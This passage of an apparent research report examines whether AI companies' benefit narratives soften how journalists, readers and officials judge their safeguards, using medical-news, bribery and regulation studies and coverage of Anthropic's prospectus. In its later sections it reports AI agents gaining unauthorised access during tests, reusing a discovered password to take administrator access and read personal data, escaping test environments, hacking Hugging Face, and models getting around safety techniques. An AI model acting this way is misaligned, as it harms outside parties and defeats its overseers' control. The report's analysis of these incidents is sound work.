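### How long the effects last

Participants in these studies gave their answers within minutes of reading. In the German article experiment, the whole survey took people about nine minutes on average, and in the search experiment the median time was under five minutes. Bingaman et al. and Brodeur et al. both call for research on how long such effects last and on the effects of repeated messages.

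The problem could be smaller or larger than a single reading suggests, depending on how quickly the effect fades and how often people read new benefit narratives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one narrative makes a reader 0.4 points more lenient and that half of the effect disappears every two weeks. After eight weeks, only 0.025 points would remain. But if she read a new narrative every two weeks, and each added the same amount, the effect just after each reading would approach 0.8 points. The effect could therefore be much smaller for an aide who once saw a launch post than for a journalist who reads every announcement.

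Surveys that follow the same people over time hint that regular exposure to technology news may affect support for AI. In Brewer et al. (2022), people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. But the researchers did not assign anyone to read technology news, and people who are already warming to AI may read more of it.

### Readers who already distrust AI companies

Anthropic's own survey found widespread distrust of AI companies, which could also weaken the effect of their good news. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

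The benefit texts in the energy experiment cited either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice of source made little difference. Neither has as obvious an interest in praising AI as a company that sells it. Readers who would believe a scientist's account of energy savings might discount the same account in a company's launch post, so the experiment may overstate the effect of companies' own messages.

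Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a reader's existing attitude matters. In the search experiment, benefit summaries improved attitudes more among people who trusted AI to provide accurate information. The effect was statistically detectable only among people who rated that trust above about 3.4 out of 6. But participants rated their trust after seeing the page, so a convincing summary may have raised it.

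Before participants read an article, Silva Luna and colleagues used a single index to measure their attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it. People who scored one point higher on the index trusted the AI 0.76 points more in the article experiment, but good news did not affect their trust any more or less than other people's. A low score could mean that someone knew little about AI rather than distrusted it, and the index did not measure trust in the companies that make AI.

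## Do journalists repeat a company's own balance of benefit and risk?

Most people won't read a 200-page system card. They are more likely to read a news story by a journalist who has picked a few points from what the company published. Any effect of pairing benefits with risks can reach these readers if the journalist keeps the company's balance between the two, but otherwise they judge the company from a different balance.

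### From press release to news story

The best evidence comes from medical news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) took 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and compared each with the research paper it announced and the news stories that followed (668 in all). They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice than the paper gave, stronger causal claims than the paper drew from a correlation, and findings from animals or cells presented as findings about people.

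| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it when the release did | Stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell findings applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures are correlations, and Sumner and colleagues point out that a press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a paper's tempting result. Copying is still the more likely explanation for most of the gap, because other research shows that journalists get much of their science news from press releases.

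For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, press releases that contained it were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to at least one story, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence intervals extended above 20 points, so a large advantage is still possible.

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) studied "spin", which is closer to a benefit narrative. Spin is reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits, for example by highlighting a favourable subgroup of patients when the main result was not significant. They found news stories for 41 trials. For 17 of these trials, the paper's abstract already contained spin, and in 16 of those cases the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news story. The other 24 abstracts had no spin, but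 three of their press releases added some, and journalists repeated it all three times. This study was also observational, and the researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin.

What the releases left out may matter more than their spin. Of the 70 releases in the full sample, 24 mentioned the treatment's safety, 14 gave any figures for it, and 10 reported the study's limitations. A journalist who relied on a typical release would have had almost nothing to write about harm, however faithfully she copied it. Assessors who read the full papers judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, while those who read only the releases judged 79% beneficial. (Different people made the two sets of judgments, which may account for part of the gap.)

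Spin was about as common in releases about trials with some for-profit funding (45%) as in the others (49%). Universities and journals also want attention, so an AI company's financial interest is not the only reason to expect a favourable slant.

### Do warnings survive?

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For most studies this was a caveat, such as a reminder that an observational study can't show that wine caused a cancer. The press offices could refuse the suggested sentence.

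Such a sentence appeared in 15% of the stories based on releases assigned a suggestion and 10% of the stories based on other releases, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was a weak test because many press offices ignored the suggestion and others had already written their own caveat. About 40% of the releases assigned a suggestion contained the sentence, compared with 17% of the others.

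Adams and colleagues also set the random assignment aside and compared stories by what the releases actually contained. When the release included a statement about cause, 20% of stories did too, compared with under 1% when it did not. This is again a correlation, since press offices that accept caveats may differ from those that refuse them, but it is consistent with the randomised result. If a fifth of stories repeat the statement, a 23-point gap between the groups of releases should produce a gap of about 4.6 points between the stories (0.23 × 0.20), close to the observed 5. This rough calculation makes it more plausible that journalists were copying the caveats, but it doesn't make the randomised result significant.

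Even on the favourable reading, four stories in five dropped the caveat. Cautious wording inside the main claim seems to have carried over into stories more often. When the strength of a release's main claim matched the evidence, 67% of the stories' main claims matched it too, compared with 39% when the release's claim did not. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that a company may get more careful coverage by writing "our safeguards stop most attempts we have tested" than by writing "our safeguards stop misuse" and adding the limitation three paragraphs later.

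The trial found no sign that caution reduces news coverage, though press officers may fear it does. In the groups with the suggested sentence, 53% of releases led to news, compared with 56% in the groups without it.

All three studies concern medical research, most of it from universities. Reporters may be more suspicious of a company selling something. An AI company's launch post also reaches customers directly.

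### The tone of AI news

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, reports that North American stories about AI lean more cautionary than those elsewhere. This suggests that journalists don't mostly copy AI companies' launch posts, since that would make AI news cheerful.

The AI risks that journalists report also vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) measured how often each country's articles reported various categories of risk, and found that countries differed significantly in every category except privacy and security. The same company document could therefore lead to quite different news in different countries. An outlet's politics may matter as well, although *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed.

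Analyses of this kind describe the articles but not the texts the journalists started from. An article with a worried tone may draw on the company's own warnings, on its critics, or on the reporter's own investigation. To find out which, researchers would need to compare each article with the document behind it, as Sumner and colleagues did for medicine. One prospectus and its coverage can illustrate such a comparison.

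### The Anthropic prospectus

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) state that the company's official purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They then refer readers to the risk factors, which start on page 26.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic on both benefit and risk. In the filing's introduction, Anthropic writes that AI, if managed well, could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". In the risk factors, it writes that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

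The risk section is very long. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, puts it at about 30% of a 240,000-word filing. The other counts of its length are similar:

| Company | Length of risk factors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 words, or 93 of 335 pages |
| Quantinuum (quantum computing) | 50,400 words |
| Meta | 15,600 words |
| SpaceX | 38 of more than 250 pages |

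The word counts come from Mills's (2026) Axios article, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The page counts come from Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press (AP) story, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Anthropic arranged its website for the share sale very differently. The sentence about cures appears near the top, above a link to the founders' letter. An 11-part video, the latest financial results and a section on customers follow, with the documents near the end. The opening lines mention reducing AI's risks, and one part of the video covers safety research. But a casual visitor would see the benefits first and have to open another document to find the 93 pages.

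### Why the law favours long lists

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement is false about something important or omits a fact the law required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Listing a danger in the risk factors makes it harder for investors who later lose money to argue that the company concealed it.

Disclosing a risk therefore costs a company less than omitting it. Suppose adding a paragraph about a risk costs $5,000 in lawyers' time and lowers the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by 1 in 100,000. The paragraph would save $10,000 on average, twice what it costs, so the company should include it even if the danger is remote and few people will read about it.

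The State of AI, a website, argues that talk of existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped its image as the safety-conscious laboratory, whereas a company makes the statements in a prospectus "under liability". That is a reason to take the filing more seriously than an executive's essay. But liability mostly discourages Anthropic from leaving out a danger its managers believe in, and does little to discourage it from including one they think very unlikely.

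Anthropic's earlier warnings add to the pressure to disclose risks in its prospectus. As Chakravorti notes, the company tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". In a lawsuit, an investor could cite any danger that executives had described in public but the company had left out of the prospectus.

Liability alone can't explain the length of Anthropic's risk section, because Meta and SpaceX wrote their prospectuses under the same law. Risk sections may have grown since Meta went public as Facebook in 2012, as Quantinuum's suggests. Anthropic probably also has more unusual risks to describe.

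Someone judging safety practice learns more from a company's admissions of past failures than from the word count. According to ABC News, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic is reporting an actual failure when it says "have been", while the warning about the future could apply to almost any security system. A company's lawyers have reason to mention past failures because describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility can mislead investors.

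### What the headlines led with

Nine news reports from 26 and 27 October, though not a systematic sample, suggest how journalists handled the mix of benefit and risk. Five led with danger: the Axios, ABC News and AP stories already mentioned, Fortune's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026).

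Two other headlines, AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) and AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), combined danger with money. AP's full headline adds the chief executive's warning of a risk to humanity. Revell's headline for Fox Business, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (2026), included neither danger nor benefit.

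Only CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) led with the good AI might do, but the summary accompanying its headline also mentions mounting concerns about AI going rogue.

Most of these journalists did not reproduce Anthropic's balance of benefit and risk. Risk factors make up less than a third of the filing, but danger appeared in seven of the nine headlines. The obvious reason is novelty. Prospectuses routinely warn of competition and regulation, and AI companies often promise cures, but Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in its risk factors.

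Journalists may also undo argument dilution when they choose which risks to report. Someone who reads the whole risk section sees the possible end of humanity listed among warnings about keeping staff, finding enough computing power and local opposition to data centres. If she averages these risks, the section may seem fairly mild. People who read only the news see the gravest risk first and don't see most of the minor ones.

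Journalists were also writing about catastrophic AI risk factors before Anthropic filed. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) gave a satirical list of invented risk factors for AI companies, starting with the collapse of civilisation. Later that month a draft of the prospectus leaked, and the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026) closed with a fear that AI could end humanity. The nine October headlines are therefore not independent reactions to the same document.

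Some of the coverage was stronger than the filing. Beneath its headline, ABC News attributes to Anthropic the view that "its products" could pose an existential risk. The passage it goes on to quote is about sufficiently advanced AI systems in general. Anthropic reports there that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns, and it makes the danger depend on a lack of appropriate safeguards. Sumner and colleagues measured the same kind of shift in medical news, where "might cause" became "causes". Here it made a warning more alarming instead of making a discovery more impressive. (Anthropic does write about its own products elsewhere in the filing, including that its most capable models could meaningfully help people seeking to develop chemical or biological weapons.)

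This case doesn't contradict the medical studies, because a prospectus is very different from a press release. A press release is short and starts with its main claim, while a journalist reading a 240,000-word prospectus has to decide what the story is. AI companies' launch posts are much more like press releases, with the achievements at the top and the test failures in another document, so journalists may follow them more closely than they would a prospectus.

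### Too much alarm or too little?

Reporters were struck by how alarming the filing was, but Mowshowitz (2026) thought it too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He also thinks it treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as a fairly ordinary matter. In his reading, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

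The wording supports his point about grammar. Anthropic presents the benefits as its own view, with "We believe", but begins the passage on existential risk with "Concerns have been raised", so readers can't tell how far the company shares those concerns.

Both reactions can be right because they are based on different comparisons. This prospectus is far more alarming than others, as a journalist who covers share sales would notice. But a reader who has followed Anthropic for years would notice that it is restrained compared with what the company's leaders have said elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, while the existential-risk passage that ABC News quotes contains no probability.

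Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a different objection. The prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents, but only as costs to Anthropic. It does not count what the company's products could cost everyone else. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which people have already suffered, and he uses it to show what is missing. One of his examples is a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and this loss of skill not at all. (He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about risks to the public.)

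The omission follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell investors what could happen to their money, but it can mislead anyone who treats those 93 pages as a full account of the danger. The loss L in the worked example's formula should include harm to everyone, while the prospectus is about the part that falls on shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. If, to use invented figures, a disaster did $5 trillion of damage and wiped out a company worth $1 trillion, the shareholders' loss would be a fifth of the total. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this problem when it warns, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

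### Did anyone examine the safeguards?

An alarming headline about the dangers of AI doesn't help readers judge whether Anthropic's tests, filters and security are any good, and a journalist can write at length about extinction without asking about them. Four of the danger-led reports do include specific facts about safety practice. The table's last column lists what a reader judging the safeguards would probably want to know next.

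| Report | What readers learned about safety practice | What they would need to know next |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | Four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests | Why the tests allowed it, and what Anthropic has changed |
| Nolan | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are | Which measurements have become less reliable |
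| ABC News | The safeguards are incomplete, and some have already failed | Which ones failed, and how often |
| Ortutay | Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons | How many similar attempts it missed |

All four therefore went beyond general talk of catastrophe. Mills gave the most concrete example, an incident in which a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. A legislator's aide could use that example to ask a precise question about how Anthropic isolates its tests.

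But every fact in the table comes from Anthropic, as does the reassurance in Mills's article that the company found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Neither Mills nor Ortutay cites an outside evaluation of the safeguards. Ortutay's one outside expert, a market strategist, comments on disclosure to investors. Mills and Ortutay chose their own emphasis, but like the medical journalists, they relied on the institution for the facts.

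Deadlines explain some of this. Axios published its story on the day of the filing, and nobody can test a company's safeguards in a few hours. Mowshowitz took two days and looked harder at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission. In the filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz did examine a specific claim, but it concerned who controls the company rather than whether its filters work.

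Coverage that leads with the dangers may even improve a company's reputation. Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", and a strategist in Ortutay's article praises the openness that American stock markets demand. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. These articles could leave readers more worried about AI and more trusting of Anthropic, partly because of disclosures that the law required. But Mills also reports Anthropic's admission that its models may advance faster than its safety measures, which gives readers a reason to hesitate before trusting the company.

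This case can't show whether the promise of cures made journalists less exacting about safeguards, because Anthropic published no version of the prospectus without that promise, so there is no other coverage to compare. The headlines do show that a benefit narrative can appear near the front of a document without making the headlines, at least when the document also contains a warning this unusual.

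## Do regulators and legislators go easier on companies that appear to do good?

Officials can respond to weak safeguards in ways that journalists and ordinary readers can't, such as by seeking fines, restricting products, or voting for stricter laws. Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public, who may judge companies differently from officials. The closest evidence on officials comes from penalties for bribery, experiments on environmental rules, and emails to American state legislators.

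### Smaller penalties for responsible companies

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. The Department of Justice and the SEC enforce it and settle almost every case by negotiation, which gives prosecutors a lot of freedom over the size of the penalty. In *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong and Liskovich (2015) examined whether companies with a better record of social responsibility paid less.

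They matched 101 cases to ratings by KLD, a firm that scored companies on about 60 indicators in areas such as employee relations, product safety and the environment. Each strength, such as introducing a notably strong retirement plan, added a point, and each concern subtracted one. Among companies with similar bribes, each extra point was associated with a penalty about $2 million lower. That is roughly 40% of the median penalty but only 10% of the mean, which a few very large penalties raised.

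Hong and Liskovich chose prosecutors because shoppers can have good reasons to favour a responsible company. A shopper may take its good works as a sign of good products, or may like the thought that some of her money goes to a good cause. Prosecutors aren't buying anything from the company when they set a penalty. In the legal theory that Hong and Liskovich use as a benchmark, an unbiased prosecutor works from the harm:

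penalty = a + k × expected harm

Here a is the cost of enforcement, which is lower when the company cooperates, and k depends partly on how likely such bribes are to be discovered. A generous retirement plan in the United States does not make a bribe in China less harmful. If two companies paid similar bribes and cooperated equally, their ratings should not affect their penalties, so a gap between the penalties would suggest a halo effect.

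Hong and Liskovich checked four other explanations for the gap:

| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible companies commit less harmful bribery | Compared the size, length and other details of the bribes | No consistent difference |
| They cooperate more | Scored official press releases for words such as "cooperation" and "guilty" | No significant relationship with ratings |
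| Companies in trouble improve their ratings | Used earlier ratings, including some from before enforcement surged after 2007 | The gap remained |
| Prosecutors avoid angering powerful companies | Accounted for campaign donations and company size | The gap remained |

These checks make the halo effect more plausible, but the direct evidence about prosecutors' feelings is weak. Press releases about better-rated companies contained somewhat more positive language on two automated measures, but one result was not statistically significant and the other was significant only at the 10% level.

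Some of the leniency may also have been legitimate. Official guidelines let prosecutors cut a penalty to 5% of a base amount or raise it to 400%, depending partly on the company's past misconduct and character. A prosecutor who thinks a decent company deserves a lighter penalty may be using this discretion as intended. Another might wrongly believe a bribe did less harm because a decent company paid it. Both would impose a smaller penalty, so researchers can't tell from the data which reasoning a prosecutor used.

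The separate parts of the rating give a little evidence about why penalties were lower. Penalties were lower for companies that scored well on products, employees and local communities, but not significantly lower for those that scored well on diversity, the environment or corporate governance. Antitrust violations and questionable advertising lower a company's product score, so a prosecutor might reasonably see the conduct behind a bad score as evidence of habitual rule-breaking. Generosity to local communities is less clearly relevant to a foreign bribery case, but that category had the largest estimated effect. Each additional point was associated with a penalty $10 million to $12 million lower, although this was significant only at the 10% level.

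The study also covers only companies that prosecutors decided to pursue. Better-rated companies were slightly less likely to be pursued, perhaps because they bribed less often or because prosecutors gave them the benefit of the doubt. If prosecutors dropped the milder cases against well-rated companies, the remaining cases against those companies would be unusually serious, and comparing penalties would understate how lenient prosecutors were.

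### The larger estimate from 2019

Well-rated companies' bribes might still have been less serious in ways that the case files don't record. To address this, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the suspected cause (here, a company's rating) and affects the outcome only through that cause.

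Their instrument was the length, in kilobytes, of the legal code in a company's headquarters state, adjusted for population. More state law may push companies towards responsible behaviour, and companies in states with longer codes did have better ratings. But most state law has little to do with what a foreign subsidiary pays an official abroad, so if companies from these states also receive smaller penalties for similar bribes, their better reputations are a likely reason.

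| Analysis | Cases | One point on the rating | Reported reduction in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Liskovich | 101 | One of about 60 indicators improves by a step | About $2 million |
| Hong and colleagues, without the instrument | 131 | One standard deviation among companies in the same industry and year | 30%, or $6.6 million |
| Hong and colleagues, with the instrument | 131 | The same | 65%, or $14.3 million |

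The 2015 and 2019 estimates are closer than they look, because one point in the later analysis represents a much bigger difference between companies. The 65% figure is also too high. It treats a coefficient of −0.65 from an analysis of logarithms as a percentage, which is accurate only for small coefficients. The exact reduction is 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%, which would take $10.5 million off the average penalty of $22 million. The same conversion reduces the 30% figure to 26%.

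Even the 48% estimate assumes that the length of a state's legal code affects the penalty only through the company's reputation. States with longer codes also had higher earnings and better-paid judges, and were less often in the South. Accounting for these differences made the estimate larger but less precise. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the length of the code and the revenue from bribes, their size, or whether companies reported themselves. But a company used to dense regulation may also employ better lawyers, who could negotiate a smaller penalty whatever its reputation. The revenue from the bribe was also missing in 48 of the 131 cases, so the researchers estimated it, mostly from the bribe's size.

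The 2019 paper also changes the explanation. Its title no longer mentions a halo effect, and its argument starts from how two sides bargain when either could go to trial. As an invented example, suppose a prosecutor expects to collect $12 million from a trial after costs, and the company expects a trial to cost it $18 million. If they split the difference, they settle at $15 million. If the company is so well liked that both sides expect a sympathetic jury, the figures might fall to $8 million and $14 million, and the settlement would fall to $11 million.

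The company saves $4 million even if its good works don't sway the prosecutor, as long as he expects them to sway jurors. Hong and colleagues think that prosecutors may also give responsible companies the benefit of the doubt. The penalties alone don't show how much each effect contributes.

A good reputation can also work against a company. In more than 500 workplace discrimination lawsuits filed between 1998 and 2008, prestigious companies were less likely to be found liable but were punished more harshly when they lost. People may give an admired company the benefit of the doubt while the facts are unclear, then judge it more severely once they believe it has betrayed their trust. Companies usually settle bribery cases before a court has established their guilt, which may be why a good reputation seems to help them in those cases.

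### When voluntary action replaces a law

Companies can also influence officials by promising to regulate themselves. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own damage to the environment. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

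The result depended on how many companies took part. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they had seen the effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article, they more cautiously described the effect as strongest when all of them joined. Officials have an obvious reason to care about participation, because a voluntary programme does nothing about the companies outside it.

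Officials can reasonably lose interest in a law when companies act voluntarily. Suppose a law would cost $60 million and prevent 100 tonnes of pollution, and preventing each tonne is worth $1 million. An official should support it. If companies voluntarily prevent 50 of those tonnes, the law would bring only $50 million in benefits at the same cost, and the official can sensibly drop it. But if they prevent only 10 tonnes, the law would still bring $90 million in benefits, and an official who dropped it would be giving the companies too much credit.

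The programmes were modest, which suggests that some participants may have made this mistake. To confirm it, researchers would need to compare how much pollution each participant thought the companies would prevent with how much the programme could prevent.

Dana and Nadler (2019) found that voluntary action by companies could increase support for a law rather than weaken it. One possible reason is that such action shows companies can afford to comply. If several AI developers already commission outside tests, for example, a legislator may find it easier to require them of all developers.

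*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) found almost no effect in either direction among 2,112 members of the public in Switzerland. Participants read about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. Some then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about companies' voluntary efforts, such as a promise to cut packaging by an amount equal to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third group read about the same efforts, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

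Reading about the voluntary efforts alone did not significantly change support for regulation. The accusation lowered ratings of the efforts' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text. Support for compulsory reporting was only 0.16 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only about the voluntary efforts, a difference significant at the 10% level. The accusation did not significantly affect support for direct regulation. As in the experiments with AI messages, people's opinions changed more than their support for regulation did.

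The result may have been weak partly because many participants already wanted strict rules. Even after the neutral text, average support for a law to drastically cut disposable products was 5.1 out of 7, which left limited room for an increase. The Swiss companies' promises may also have seemed less complete than a programme that a whole industry had joined.

These experiments are most relevant to AI companies' safety frameworks, which, like a voluntary limit on pollution, are promises about the harm that a law would address. An official who relaxes after reading a safety framework may be giving it too much credit, but it does provide some evidence about that harm. The experiments are less relevant to benefit narratives such as OpenAI's protein post, which contains no information about jailbreaks.

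### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, ran a field experiment on American state legislators. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they sent each of the roughly 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others had expert information and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank.

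The researchers recorded whether recipients clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the basic email, about as much as expert information did. If 10 in 100 recipients had responded to the basic email, a 30% increase would mean that 13 responded to a story. Emails about AI's social and ethical effects drew as much engagement as those about economics and geopolitics, among both Republicans and Democrats.

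This is unusually good evidence about officials because the legislators were doing their normal work and had not signed up for a survey. But clicking on a link shows only that they paid attention. The experiment did not measure how they judged any company, and someone who opens the story of a wrongful arrest may well become stricter. It suggests only that a vivid account of a cure could get as much of an office's attention as a technical briefing, though a vivid account of a failed safeguard might too.

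Legislators were more likely to engage with the emails if their state had not yet passed laws on AI or if their legislature had more resources. Some legislatures have many full-time staff, while others meet for only a month a year. The link with resources is worrying because the offices with the least help in checking a company's claims were also less likely to accept an offer of information.

Legislators may also do less because they think someone else is dealing with the problem. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which state legislators read a message from a constituent. Some messages mentioned private politics, which means pressuring companies directly, for example through a boycott. Those messages made legislators of both parties less likely to engage with the constituent, and Republicans less likely to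 say they would take policy action.

Druckman and Valdes propose that legislators may expect less credit for changing a policy when private pressure could achieve the same thing, or may think that they are less needed. Neither explanation requires legislators to have a good opinion of companies. Similarly, an aide might give AI safety lower priority after reading a long account of a company's own safeguards, even if she thought no better of the company.

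### How supervising AI developers is different

The most advanced AI models come from a small number of companies, so the same officials deal with the same companies repeatedly. Their impressions probably come from years of meetings, reports and incidents, and a single launch post may add little. Small numbers also make it easier for an industry to organise a voluntary programme that nearly everyone joins, which is when Malhotra and colleagues saw the strongest effect. (Even a programme that included every leading American developer would leave out foreign ones.)

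The question is harder to study for AI developers because there have been far too few penalties against them for an analysis like Hong and Liskovich's. Hong and Liskovich had 101 bribery cases and still had to worry that a few extreme penalties would skew their results.

Some AI regulators employ technical staff who can judge a developer's tests for themselves. The physicians in the FDA's experiment judged the rigour of research accurately even when it was presented in a glossy leaflet, so expertise may give some protection. But legislators and their aides make many of the decisions about AI, and they are usually generalists.

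Regulators can also demand evidence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A regulator with these powers can test a model's safeguards instead of inferring their quality from the company's reputation.

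The power to demand documents does not fully protect regulators from being swayed by a company's good image, though. Bribery prosecutors have that power, and better-rated companies still paid less. Evidence can establish what happened but leave open how severely to punish it. For a company with a global turnover of €10 billion, the Commission could choose any fine up to €300 million. Prosecutors in a bribery case can start from the money that changed hands, but there is no comparable figure for an AI agent that escapes from a test. With less to base the fine on, the Commission could be influenced more by its general impression of the company.

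A good impression might matter even more before an investigation begins. An official who thinks highly of a developer may never ask for the test results that would change his mind. Studies of penalties can't detect this kind of leniency, because the cases it prevents never appear in the data.

Being lenient only towards admired companies would also make officials worse at telling strong safety practice from weak. Suppose two developers have equally poor safeguards, but one is famous for its medical research. An official who passes the famous one and fails the other is judging safeguards by medical research. Unless companies that do good also tend to have better safeguards, the official will pass more weak developers without getting better at recognising strong ones.

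### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

Authorities have recently taken a hard line with companies that publish a lot about the good they do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

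These actions show that benefit narratives don't make a company immune. Such narratives may still make officials more lenient, but nobody knows whether California or the Commission would have acted sooner or asked for more if the same incidents had happened at a company with no reputation for good works.

Both actions also followed serious incidents that the public knew about. If admired companies get the benefit of the doubt mainly while the facts are unclear, leniency should be least likely after a publicised break-in. It would be more likely in the months before, when officials were deciding whether to ask how the companies isolated their tests. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies about this by mid-October, but that was after the Hugging Face attack.

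Anthropic has cultivated an image as the more safety-conscious of the two companies, but the Commission reportedly plans to investigate both. This equal treatment would count against leniency only if the companies' incidents were equally serious. If Anthropic's were worse, officials could still have gone easier on it, whereas if they were milder, its reputation may not have helped it, or may even have led officials to hold it to a higher standard.

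## Which layouts could keep the two judgments apart, and how could they be tested?

A good layout would let readers weigh a technology's benefits when they decide whether its risks are worth taking, but keep those benefits from affecting how they judge the company's safeguards.

Removing benefits from company reports would be the wrong way to keep the two judgments apart. In the earlier worked example, an expected loss of 150 was acceptable for a benefit of 200 but not for one of 100. An official who reads only about the risks can't tell those two cases apart. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, argue that governments need thorough reports on dangerous abilities to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Governments need reports on benefits for the same reason. The official would also still read about the benefits in launch posts and newspapers, often with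 less evidence.

### Separate documents

A company could describe its benefits in one document and its safety findings in another. Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for models that anyone can download, because they found that developers often bury safety information in a model's general description. Their template has a space for intended uses but leaves out performance scores unrelated to safety. Developers would record how the model responded to harmful requests, including those made through role-play or over several turns, and list known failures and anything they had not tested.

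*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) gives another reason to reserve space for safety. It analysed ten model cards and three earlier studies of such cards, and found that developers mostly emphasised abilities and reliability while overlooking matters such as fairness and users' autonomy.

The main drawback of separate documents is that many people will read only the one about benefits. In the FDA's experiments with online drug promotions, few people clicked the link to the risks. Readers may also still confuse the two subjects, since people who saw an asthma awareness message confused its content with that of a separate drug advertisement. The legislator's aide already has this layout, because she read about OpenAI's proteins and its jailbreak results in different documents.

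Chae and colleagues acknowledge the objection that required disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that safety cards are for technically capable readers, which is a fair answer for software developers but not for the aide.

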